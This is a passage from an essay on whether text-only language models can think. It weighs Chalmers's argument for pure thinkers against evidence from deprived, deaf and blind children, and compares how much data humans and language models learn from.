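The child and the statue have to develop a mind under poor conditions, so they are relevant to learning, while the floating man and Unger's being start with a finished mind and are relevant to what a mind needs once it exists. Mary has nearly everything. Premise 5 is plainly false of her, and she would do very well on almost any written exam.

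None of the five closely resembles a text-only model, which has language but no senses. The child and the statue lack language, and Mary has senses. The closest match is a being that Chalmers imagined for this comparison, after arguing that thought is possible without any senses.

### The sense-thought thesis

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* is Chalmers's 2023 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. It challenges a common argument that language models have no genuine thought because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers calls the premise that thought requires senses the sense-thought thesis: "Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense." More precisely, it is necessarily true that anyone who thinks a thought at time *t* was able to sense at *t* or earlier.

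The words "having had" allow for an adult who can still think after losing every sense. Another wording, closer to Aristotle's view, requires senses or something like them, such as visual imagery, at the time of the thought. Chalmers notes that this wording better fits Unger's being, which never sensed anything but might have imagery.

The word "necessarily" extends the thesis from humans to every possible thinker. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but rejected the wider version because they believed God and the angels think without senses. Chalmers focuses on the wider version because AI systems are not human.

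His standard example of thinking is judging that something is the case. He counts a capacity as a sense if it brings in information from outside, involves sensory experience, or represents things in a picture-like way. The feeling of one's own limbs counts, but introspection does not. This broad definition makes the thesis harder to refute.

### The case for pure thinkers

A pure thinker, in Chalmers's definition, can think but has never been able to sense and lacks even imagery. He argues that such a being is possible:

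1. People can conceive of a pure thinker, with no contradiction in sight.
2. Whatever people can conceive in this way is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to reject either the conception or the step from it to possibility.
3. There is no good defeater.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

To make step 1 easy, he begins with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He also mentions Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, in which an AI starts to think before it has any senses.

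Such a system is harder to conceive of than it sounds if thought has to be conscious. In *Consciousness and Thought* (2008), Chalmers proposed a similar being called Thinko, a mathematician with conscious thoughts but no sensory experience. Turner (2020) explains in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness* how a sceptic could respond. The experience of understanding a sentence might be something more than the sound of the words, yet never occur without some sound, image or inner speech. Philosophers often compare two people who hear the same English sentence, only one of whom understands it. The comparison may show that understanding adds something to the sound, but not that understanding can occur on its own.

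Turner suggests that meditation and sensory-deprivation tanks could provide evidence of thought without sensation. But people who meditate or float in tanks have used their senses all their lives, so their reports are evidence, at most, of thinking without present sensation. Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious. But he avoids the difficulty by noting that they could exist even if all conscious experience were sensory, as long as a being can think without being conscious.

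Step 2 moves from what people can conceive to what is possible, and the history of science and mathematics gives reasons for caution. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water without hydrogen, which is impossible because water is H₂O. For more than three centuries, mathematicians could conceive of a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, but none exists. Chalmers's principle allows for both cases, because a chemical discovery and a mathematical proof are both defeaters. But this means his conclusion is only as secure as the search for defeaters has been thorough. He accepts this, calling his arguments quick and "far from conclusive".

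### Possible defeaters

The objection Chalmers considers most important is that thinking may have a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that every clear case of thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O. A machine without senses would then only do something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that the concept of thinking is not so closely tied to humans, since Martians could think in a very different way. Even if it were, a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

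This reply works for a being that meets every condition in the ordinary concept of thinking. A critic may deny that a machine without senses meets them, on the grounds that thoughts have to be about something and nothing in such a machine is about anything. That objection does not rely on a hidden essence, and the joke word does not answer it.

The other candidates are general theories of the mind. In each case, Chalmers accepts that the theory may hold for some thoughts and denies that it holds for all of them:

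- Strong concept empiricism, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended for humans, makes sensory experience or representation a part of every concept. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" and much less so for "two". He reads current research as showing that human thought uses both sensory and non-sensory representations, with strong evidence for non-sensory ones in mathematics. Even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have non-sensory concepts.
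- Strong externalism makes relations to the environment a part of every thought. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid that people call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. People there who are just like us on the inside would still mean something different by the word. Chalmers accepts the lesson for "water" but sees no such case for "two" or "plus".
- The strong extended-mind thesis makes active use of outside tools a part of all thinking. Chalmers and Andy Clark are known for arguing that *some* thinking extends into tools, but they did so by comparing it with thinking inside the head, which they took for granted.
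- Strong embodied and enactive theories make bodily processes or movement a part of all thinking. Chalmers cites reviews that favour the weaker versions. Arithmetic may require mental action, he says, but it is much less plausible that it requires the ability to move.

He can fairly use the same reply each time, because the sense-thought thesis covers all thought, and a single kind of thought without senses is enough to refute it. A defender of the thesis could still respond that concepts depend on one another. Perhaps nobody can have the concept "two" without some concept of things to count, and perhaps nobody can have that without perceiving things. Evidence that "two" is not itself a sensory concept would not answer this objection.

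Chalmers would have to explain where a pure thinker's concepts get their content. He offers no full theory, but he favours the view that abstract concepts get it largely from their role in the thinker's own reasoning. Roughly, a state means "two" because of how the thinker adds, compares and infers with it. Harnad and other defenders of sensory grounding deny that relations among symbols can supply this content. So the dispute over step 3 is largely about what gives concepts their meaning.

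### What a pure thinker could think

If pure thinkers are possible, the thesis is false, even if they can only do arithmetic. Chalmers thinks they could do far more. He sees no obstacle to their thinking "I think, therefore I am", which uses only concepts of self, thought and logic. He thinks they could also have concepts such as object, property, cause, law, chance and truth. With these, a pure thinker could wonder whether another thinker exists, or whether something outside it causes its thoughts. It could also consider a scientific hypothesis of the form "there are three quantities that vary together according to such-and-such a law".

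A pure thinker would find it harder to know whether any of this is true. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might build a small science to explain the patterns in them. Without introspection, it would be largely limited to what it could work out by reason alone.

A pure thinker could not fully have the concepts red, painful or loud. It would lack a full grasp of walking or dancing, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could not think of "this" or "that" object in front of it. It probably could not think of Barack Obama or of water as such, since nothing would connect it to either. At best it might form a description that happened to fit them. The slides for the address, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers, 2023), include "now" and "before" among the concepts a pure thinker could plausibly have. The published text is more cautious about time and suggests that the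 thinker might get the concept of time by noticing that its thoughts follow one another.

Chalmers calls such beings largely structuralist thinkers, at least about everything outside the mind. They could grasp how things are related but not what the things are like. In his slides, he compares them to someone with red-green colour blindness, who lacks the sensory concept of red but knows how red relates to other colours.

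The philosopher Catherine Wilson, writing about Descartes's immortal souls, thought that minds without bodies would be "numb and inert" and almost nothing. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he denies that a mind able to do mathematics and speculate about the universe is almost nothing.

### A pure thinker that can talk

A text-only model has input and output, which a paradigm pure thinker lacks. Chalmers therefore introduces the "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. Words reach it through some digital channel, or by what he calls linguistic telepathy, rather than by sight, hearing or touch.

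Whether such a being has a sense depends on the definition. Text counts as a sense if any outside input does, and it also counts under Chalmers's broad definition. Someone who uses that definition has to drop the premise that language models have no senses. If a sense requires rich experience or picture-like representation, text probably does not qualify.

Language greatly widens what the being can think about. After reading that Obama was a US president and comes from Hawaii, a thinker/talker could think about Obama himself, much as newspaper readers think about people they have never met. Obama helped to cause the use of his name, which other people passed on until it reached the thinker/talker. Chalmers applies the same argument to "water". If one thinker/talker were on Earth and an identical one on Twin Earth, the first would use the word to refer to H₂O and the second to XYZ.

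A thinker/talker could also learn by testimony and look for explanations of the text it receives. Chalmers's slides give the example of a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall. The simplest explanation of the answers is a network of stations connected in a certain order, so a system that explained them well would have something like a subway map.

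A text-only learner would not fully grasp red, bodily action or, arguably, space. That gap might not show in conversation or on a written test. Chalmers argues that an ideally rational Mary, who could draw every conclusion from her physical knowledge, might answer all the same questions about red before leaving her room as after. An ordinary Mary might find some of them easier once she had seen red.

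The thinker/talker does not show that anything can *come to* understand language from text alone, because Chalmers assumes the understanding from the start. This matters most when he has it infer the causes of its inputs, since it needs concepts before it can state a hypothesis about those causes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* makes the related point that weighing hypotheses cannot by itself explain how a learner came to understand them. Text can supply plenty of evidence about subways, but whether it can also supply the idea of a place is a separate question.

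Chalmers does not say that existing language models are thinker/talkers. He claims to have answered one objection, that they lack senses, but there are others. For example, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued from considerations about rationality that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject that argument but suggest that if the models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. Such a mind would be rather different from a pure thinker that proves theorems.

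### Growing a mind and having one

Chalmers grants that a human born with no working senses, including the bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think, given normal biology and today's medicine. He knows of no actual case. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, had the senses of touch, smell and taste, and was not born deaf or blind.

This concession is compatible with his conclusion, because thought could depend on the senses in two ways. The dependence may be developmental, meaning that a human brain needs the senses to develop the ability to think. A stone arch depends in this way on the wooden frame that holds its stones during construction. Once the last stone is in place, the builders remove the frame and the arch stands. The dependence may instead be constitutive, like the arch's dependence on its stones. In that case, sensing or its traces are part of thought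 itself, and no being could think without them, however it came to exist.

Observing a deprived child cannot show whether senses and company are part of thinking or only needed to develop it, since the child would fail to think in either case. A better test would be to produce a thinker that never had them. Unger's being is only imagined to be such a thinker, but a text-only model would be a real example if it could think.

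Premise 5 requires only developmental dependence, because it is a prediction about what a deprived human would be able to do, not why. Chalmers's concession supports the premise for a human with no senses at all. The premise is also plausible for Arnobius's child, at least for anything that involves language, but he is deprived of company and variety, so his case is not evidence about the senses.

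People who defend language models need more than premise 5. They need thinking to depend on sensing only for its development, at least for the abilities they have in mind. If thinking consisted partly in sensing, a text-only model would lack part of what thinking is, and no amount of text could make up for it. Defenders could then no longer excuse the model's failures by its deprived conditions. Chalmers's argument gives them good support on arithmetic and logic but almost none on redness.

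A human brain would probably not develop normally without input from the senses, but the same may not be true of a network. A network trained on text receives the kind of input its training procedure is designed to use. A reader of The Gradient imagined a person in a black box. Even if that person never learned to think, we would therefore learn nothing about how far a network could get.

A fair comparison also faces a practical obstacle. The human counterpart of a text-only model would have language but no senses, and children can learn language only through hearing, sight or touch. No human could grow up as a pure thinker/talker without the telepathy Chalmers imagines. Real people who have lost one or two senses, or grown up with almost no company, each resemble the model in some respects but not others.

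## Real cases of deprivation

Nobody may raise a child in Arnobius's underground room as an experiment, but illness, cruelty and bad policy have deprived real children of language, company, sight or hearing. If premise 5 is true, such people should show little of the competence that people credit to humans. Whether they do depends on what each of them lacked, for how long, and what they could still learn once they had it.

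### Victor and Genie

*Nature's Experiments, Society's Closures* (1997) examines Victor of Aveyron, Helen Keller and a girl known as Genie as three of the best-authenticated cases of children who spent years without language or culture.

Victor was about twelve when people caught him in 1800, and nobody knows how long he had lived alone in the woods. The physician Jean Itard taught him in Paris for about five years. Victor learned to follow simple requests, help around the house and recognise some written words, but he never learned to speak. Itard blamed this on his years of isolation. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel thought Victor had been mentally disabled from birth, which could also explain why someone had abandoned him. No record of his early childhood exists to show who was right.

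Genie heard almost no language from about the age of two until she was thirteen. Her father kept her shut in a bedroom near Los Angeles, tied to a chair for much of the time, and beat her for making noise. The authorities discovered her in 1970, and the linguist Susan Curtiss followed her progress for several years. Genie learned hundreds of words and joined them into short phrases whose meaning was usually clear, but she did not acquire ordinary English grammar. For instance, she could not form questions properly. She did far better on some tests of spatial perception than on tests of language.

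Genie's progress suggests that people can still learn words in their teens but find it much harder to learn the grammar of a first language. However, she had also been beaten and underfed, and doctors never established whether she had a disability from birth, so her difficulty with grammar may not have come only from hearing too little language.

### Children in Romanian institutions

Neither Victor nor Genie had a counterpart who started out the same and grew up normally. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project comes closer to providing one, because it compared foster care with life in Romania's institutions for abandoned children. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports that in many such institutions, each caregiver looks after many children, the schedule is rigid, and children spend long periods alone with little attention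 from adults. These children could see, hear and move, and they heard some speech. They mainly lacked someone who talked and played with them.

*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes a study of 136 children recruited from six institutions in Bucharest at an average age of 22 months. A paediatrician had excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormal head size. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to a foster family and which would receive care as usual. They also recruited 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families. Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the team built and paid for its own network.

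Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, report the IQ scores of 135 of these people at about 18.

| Group | People tested | Average IQ at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution, then assigned to foster care | 49 | 73.5 |
| Institution, assigned to care as usual | 46 | 64.7 |
| Never in an institution | 40 | 94.8 |

Because children were randomly assigned to foster care, the difference of about 9 points between the first two groups is good evidence that foster care raised IQ and that the benefit was still present nearly 14 years after the trial ended. The figure may understate the effect of a stable family, because the analysis counted all children in their original groups. Many of the care-as-usual children later moved to government foster care, and only 20 of the 49 in the foster group stayed with their original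 foster family.

The difference of about 21 points between the foster group and the children who had never lived in an institution is harder to interpret, because children were not abandoned at random. The foster children's first two years may have caused lasting harm, but they may also have had worse nutrition or prenatal care, which the researchers could not examine. Humphreys and colleagues therefore call the family-raised group a comparison group rather than a control group.

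They also looked for the part of foster care that helped. Observers had rated videos of each child with a preferred caregiver at 30 and 42 months, and the quality of that care statistically accounted for about half of the effect on IQ. The effect was clearest in verbal comprehension, at 11 points, while the 6-point effect in perceptual reasoning was not statistically reliable. This fits the idea that company matters partly because it brings language, although the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as better food or schools.

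A second group of Romanian children went to adoptive families abroad. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes a study of 165 of them, who had spent between a few months and three and a half years in institutions, alongside 52 adopted children who had not been deprived. According to Humphreys and colleagues, children who spend more than six months in an institution may be particularly likely to suffer harm to their IQ.

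These studies are mixed evidence for premise 5. An average IQ of 65 is very low, and five participants in the Bucharest study were too impaired to take the test. But most of the deprived children became adults who could understand and answer the questions, which is far more than Arnobius predicted. However, the Romanian children were less isolated than the child Arnobius imagined, because they had each other and his child had only a silent nurse.

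### Deaf children who invent their own signs

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If the parents don't sign and the child can't make out speech, the child receives almost no language, even in an affectionate family. *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) describes earlier work by Gleitman and others on such children, who invented their own gestures for communicating, now known as home sign. Their gesture systems developed in an order and at a pace similar to those of ordinary language learning.

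A child with company can therefore begin making a language without receiving one. Landau and Gleitman take this as evidence that children come equipped with a rudimentary plan for language. Such a plan is a prior, something a learner brings to its data. The children's hearing relatives did not supply it, since they generally gestured less systematically than the children did.

Home sign stays limited as long as one child is its only fluent user. In Nicaragua, most deaf people had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when new schools in Managua began to bring hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success, while the children pooled their home signs in the playground and on the bus. Younger children who joined in the 1980s learned the shared signs and made them more systematic. The result, Nicaraguan Sign Language, is now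 a full language. When Ann Senghas and colleagues asked people to retell a cartoon in which a character rolls down a hill, hearing Nicaraguans tended to show the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Younger signers tended to use one sign for rolling and then another for descending, much as spoken languages use separate words.

Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied Nicaraguan adults who had never had such a community and communicated by home sign, though they had jobs and handled money. When they told someone how many things were in a group of more than three, they held up roughly the right number of fingers, but often not exactly the right number. This fits Arnobius's view that his man could not say what twice two is. It also complicates Chalmers's arithmetic-only thinker, because some human ideas that seem to need no senses, such as "exactly seven", apparently depend on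 learning a counting system from other people.

### Helen Keller

Helen Keller was learning to talk when she lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. For the next five years she communicated by touch and home signs, miming the cutting and buttering of bread when she wanted some. Shortly before she turned seven, her parents hired a teacher, Anne Sullivan, who spelled words into her hand. Keller later wrote that at first she copied the finger movements without knowing that words existed. About a month later, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller understood that the movements were a name for the water. She later earned a degree and wrote several books.

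People who think words need grounding in the senses cite Keller's experience at the pump. She could already produce correct spellings, but they became words for her only when she connected one of them to something she could feel. Her later learning is cited by people who think language alone can carry meaning. In an essay on Big Think, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield points out that Keller came to grasp "cloud", "birdsong" and "red", none of which she could see or hear. He concludes that words get meaning from their relations to other words as well as from the things they name.

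Both sides can be right, because the pump is about how Keller got started and "birdsong" is about how far she could go afterwards. Harnad takes the same position, as he thinks words can be grounded through other words only if some words connect to direct experience. Keller's case is weaker evidence that a learner could *begin* with words alone, because she had touch, smell, taste, a moving body, an attentive teacher and nineteen months of sight and hearing. Even "water" was not quite new to her, since it was one of the few words she remembered from before her illness, and she had gone on making a sound for it.

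### What people born blind know about the visible world

Unlike Keller, who could see for her first nineteen months, people born blind have no early experience of sight. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. He suggested that someone blind who learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" described how the flowers feel.

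Landau and Gleitman followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years. Their speech started slightly late, then developed normally. Blind children use the words "look" and "see" as early as many sighted children, so the researchers tested what one blind three-year-old meant by them, and compared her with four sighted children in blindfolds. When told to "look at the table", the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. The blind girl kept her head still and moved her hands all over it. When told to touch it but not look, she only banged on it. For her, "look" meant exploring something with her hands.

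She also knew that it meant something different for other people. When asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned around to show it. When asked to keep her mother from seeing an object, she blocked it with her body. She therefore understood that sighted people see at a distance, in a straight line, and not through obstacles.

To find out how she could have learned this, Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of her with her mother. The mother tended to say "look" and "see" when an object was within the child's reach, but she used most other verbs then too. Her grammar gave more clues. People say "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home", because one can perceive an event but cannot put it anywhere. These patterns, together with whether an object was nearby, were enough to tell every common verb apart. A text-only model has the grammatical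 clues but not the objects, so this explanation supports both sides, much as Keller's story does.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, they counted how often each group put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

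| What people sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though it was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with the same one or two words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned how things look by remembering what sighted people told them, the two groups should have agreed most about colour.

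Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all the blind participants said that birds have feathers, but 30% said that elephants have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference works badly for colour because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but are not closely related. It is sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said skin because the scales are so small.

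Another explanation, which Locke could offer, is that blind people know shapes and textures by touch, so a description of a shape gives them something to imagine, while "white" is only a word to them. Kim and colleagues admit that their data cannot fully rule this out.

A later study by the same group suggests that blind people understand more about colour than which things have which colour. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes the study's two questions. The first was what colour a given thing usually is, and sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did. The second was how likely two things of the same kind are to have the same colour, and both groups gave the same pattern of answers. Two bananas or two stop signs probably match, but two pairs of trousers may not. Both groups also gave sensible reasons. Some blind participants, for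 example, thought that polar bears were black because black absorbs heat. Polar bears have white fur, but the skin beneath it is black. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny said that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

For *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. Half the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy-tale book, and half do not, such as an instruction manual. Individual blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind people tended to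 explain their answers by what the maker wanted, for instance to attract children, while sighted people also mentioned books they owned. The answers of a text-only version of GPT-4 correlated with those of both groups at about 0.5.

The blind adults in Bedny's two full-sample studies described here came from conventions of the US National Federation of the Blind, and those in the animal study averaged more than 15 years of education, so they may know more about the visible world than most blind people do. People can also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

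In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared how the brain supports colour knowledge in sighted people and in people blind from birth or soon after. Some brain regions supported this knowledge only in the sighted, but one region, in the left anterior temporal lobe, supported it in both groups. Bi's review *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* proposes that people store such knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language. If so, sighted people also have a kind of colour knowledge that does not depend on having seen colours, and someone without sight lacks only the sensory form.

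### Seeing without acting

Learners usually act and perceive at the same time, so it is hard to tell what they gain from acting as opposed to perceiving. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the two in an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They raised most of the kittens in the dark until they were old enough to walk steadily. Then, for three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped cylinder, harnessed to a bar that carried the other kitten in a small basket. The basket moved whenever the first kitten did, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only one caused the movement.

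The walking kittens soon used sight normally. They stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided a glass floor over an apparent drop. The carried kittens did none of these things reliably until they had spent two days moving freely in a lighted room.

The carried kittens give reason to doubt that video can replace a body, because they saw the scene move without controlling the movement, as someone watching a video does. However, the experiment tested only the visual control of movement, not whether the carried kittens could recognise objects or learn other things by watching.

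Something similar may hold for other abilities in human infants. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, note that infants who crawl are better than those who don't at telling an object from its mirror image. This could just mean that some infants develop faster in every way. But Chen and Monroy also describe an experiment that randomly assigned 30 six-month-olds who could not yet crawl to practise moving around in a wheeled walker or to join a control group. The infants who practised became better at the mirror-image task.

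### Company, language and the senses

Of all these people, those who lacked company or language lost the most. Genie could see and hear but never acquired normal grammar. The Romanian children had all their senses and averaged an IQ of 65 to 74. People born blind grow up with a family and a language, and their knowledge of even visible things is in many respects close to that of sighted people. Deaf children whose parents sign learn sign language on a normal schedule, so when other deaf children fall behind, it is mostly because they lack an accessible language.

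The comparison isn't entirely fair. The Bucharest researchers measured general ability, while Bedny's group tested knowledge of particular things, such as elephants and bananas. Hauptman and colleagues included only people whose blindness did not come from brain damage, whereas nobody could screen the institutionalised children for everything that had gone wrong before they arrived. Blindness also delays some early learning. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that most blind children at first have a smaller vocabulary than sighted children of their age. Still, the difference between adults who went to college and adults with an IQ of about 65 seems too large for these problems to explain fully.

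The word "deprived" in premise 5 therefore covers two very different predictions. The one about people without language and company is largely right, but the one about people who lack one sense, or even two, and have language and company is largely wrong. This is awkward for defenders of language models, because the people who did worst lacked language, which a text-only model has in enormous amounts. People who learn about colour only through words are closer to the model's situation, and they did rather well.

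Defenders can reply that nobody in these cases lacked every sense. A blind person who hears that a ball is round has held round things, and a deaf person who reads that a bell is loud has felt vibrations. Language may fill one gap only because the other senses support it, as touch did for Keller at the pump. Trott also cautions against treating blind people and language models as comparable. The studies show that a person can understand words about sight without seeing, but not how much of that understanding would remain without touch, hearing, movement and conversation.

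### The injured learner

The main objection to using these cases is that deprivation can damage the learner. Normal brain development depends on certain input, such as patterned light, speech and human contact. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* distinguishes sensitive periods, when experience has stronger effects than it would later, from critical periods, when missing input causes a permanent loss of function. Lasting visual deficits after an infant loses the use of an eye are a standard example of such a loss.

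Even a short period without sight can have effects. Chen and Monroy describe 14 premature infants whose eyes were covered for seven days during light treatment for jaundice. Afterwards their preference for face-like patterns was weaker than before, and weaker than that of 15 premature infants who had not had the treatment. The harm from institutions can also be seen in the brain. *Normalization of EEG activity* cites studies that found less grey and white matter in children who had lived in institutions than in other children. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* cites work on adults adopted from Romanian orphanages as children, whose unusual brain structure partly explained their lower IQ.

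Brains also adapt when a sense is missing. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language in people born blind, and some evidence suggests that they understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do. So a brain without sight receives less data, but it also uses some of its parts differently.

Most of the cases also involved causes of harm that are not part of the thought experiment. Genie suffered abuse and hunger, Keller had a serious illness, Victor may have been disabled before he was abandoned, and the Romanian children may have had poor food and prenatal care.

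One way to tell an injured learner from one that only lacked data is to supply the missing experience and see how quickly the learner catches up. The carried kittens needed two days, so they had probably lacked little except practice. Keller caught up within years. Genie and many of the Bucharest children never did, despite years of better care. The test is imperfect because healthy people also find some things harder to learn as they get older. Researchers studying children from institutions also find it hard to separate the effects of when deprivation happened from those of how long it lasted.

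Engineers can store an untrained neural network for thirteen years and then train it as if it were new. But if a child deprived of language for thirteen years does badly afterwards, the deprivation may have caused damage, in which case the result is weak evidence of how a healthy learner would do with the same meagre input.

Premise 5 still holds as a prediction, since an injured person does show less competence, but this objection weakens the use defenders make of it. They want the deprived human to be a control, a learner of known ability in the model's circumstances, so that any failure must come from the circumstances. Real deprivation also changes the learner, so the comparison mixes the two effects, contrary to premise 1. Injury makes the deprived human do worse than a healthy learner with equally little input, which makes the machine look better by comparison than it should. A cleaner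 control would need healthy learners whose experience researchers can fully determine, which is possible for newborn chicks and machines but not for children.

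## How much data humans and language models learn from

Researchers can estimate how much a healthy child experiences, though they cannot control all of it. Premise 3 is that a language model has received far more text than any human. This is easy to confirm by counting words, but if the count includes what a child sees, the child's total can be larger than the model's.

### Counting words

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) gives the usual pair of figures. A 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, and Meta's Llama 3 (2024) learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many as the child. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but its figures differ by about five.

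The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, suggests imagining someone who reads day and night at 250 words a minute:

250 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 131 million words a year

11.25 trillion ÷ 131 million ≈ 86,000 years

The same reader would get through the 13-year-old's 100 million words in about nine months.

The figure for the child is a rough extrapolation from estimates for children under four, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Those estimates alone would suggest tens of millions of words by age 12. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 16 to 156 million by age 13. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400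 million.

The amount of data models learn from keeps growing. GPT-3 (2020) learned from 500 billion tokens. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the Chinese company DeepSeek's model learned from more than 32 trillion. At the same conversion rate, that is 24 trillion words, or over 180,000 years of reading. This conversion is rough because the rate is for English, and the corpus also contains other languages and a lot of computer code. *mai 1*, a set of technical notes on a Microsoft model, reports that the model's pretraining processed 30 trillion tokens in 459 hours, or about 19 days.

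Companies often keep the size of their training data secret, so figures for the strongest models are guesses. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates that these models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He assumes that a person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to 200 million tokens by adulthood, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

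His figure for the human is reasonable. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours and 210 million words, though that would be 280 million tokens. The ratio is more doubtful. With 200 million for the human, 10 trillion tokens gives a ratio of 50,000, and 100 trillion gives 500,000. A ratio of a million would take 200 trillion tokens, the top of his range. The largest published figure in the LessWrong post is 40 trillion, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which gives a ratio of 200,000.

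### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how many bits enter a person's senses each second and how many show up in what the person does.

The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so Zheng and Meister put the input to the senses at roughly a billion. They estimate the rate for behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist types two words of five characters every second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because the text before it makes it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People memorising cards or solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded reach similar rates. Reading and speech are faster, at around 30 to 45 bits a second.

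According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), the lower figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. It includes which key the typist hits, because that changes the text, but not how hard the typist hits it.

The signal that the eyes send to the brain lies between the two. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. The LessWrong post instead uses an estimate by Koch and colleagues, who recorded from guinea-pig retinas under natural conditions and put the actual rate for a human eye at about 10 million bits a second. The post raises this to only 12 million for both eyes together, because they see much the same scene.

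The table below applies these rates to 18 years of 16 waking hours a day, or 380 million seconds. For the model, it uses DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens. Stored at about 16 bits each, these come to 5.1 × 10¹⁴ bits.

| What one counts | Human at 18 | Model | Who had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 210 million | 24 trillion | Model, about 110,000 times |
| Bits entering the senses | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | Human, about 740 times |
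| Bits leaving the eyes | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | Human, about 9 times |
| Bits that affect behaviour | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | Model, about 130,000 times |

The human has had hundreds of times more data than the model or 100,000 times less, depending on where one measures between the eye and the hand. Counting the 16 bits used to store each token also favors the model. At Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per character, a token of about four characters holds only 4 bits. That reduces the model's lead in the last row to a factor of about 34,000 and raises the human's lead in the second row to about 3,000.

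### LeCun's four-year-old

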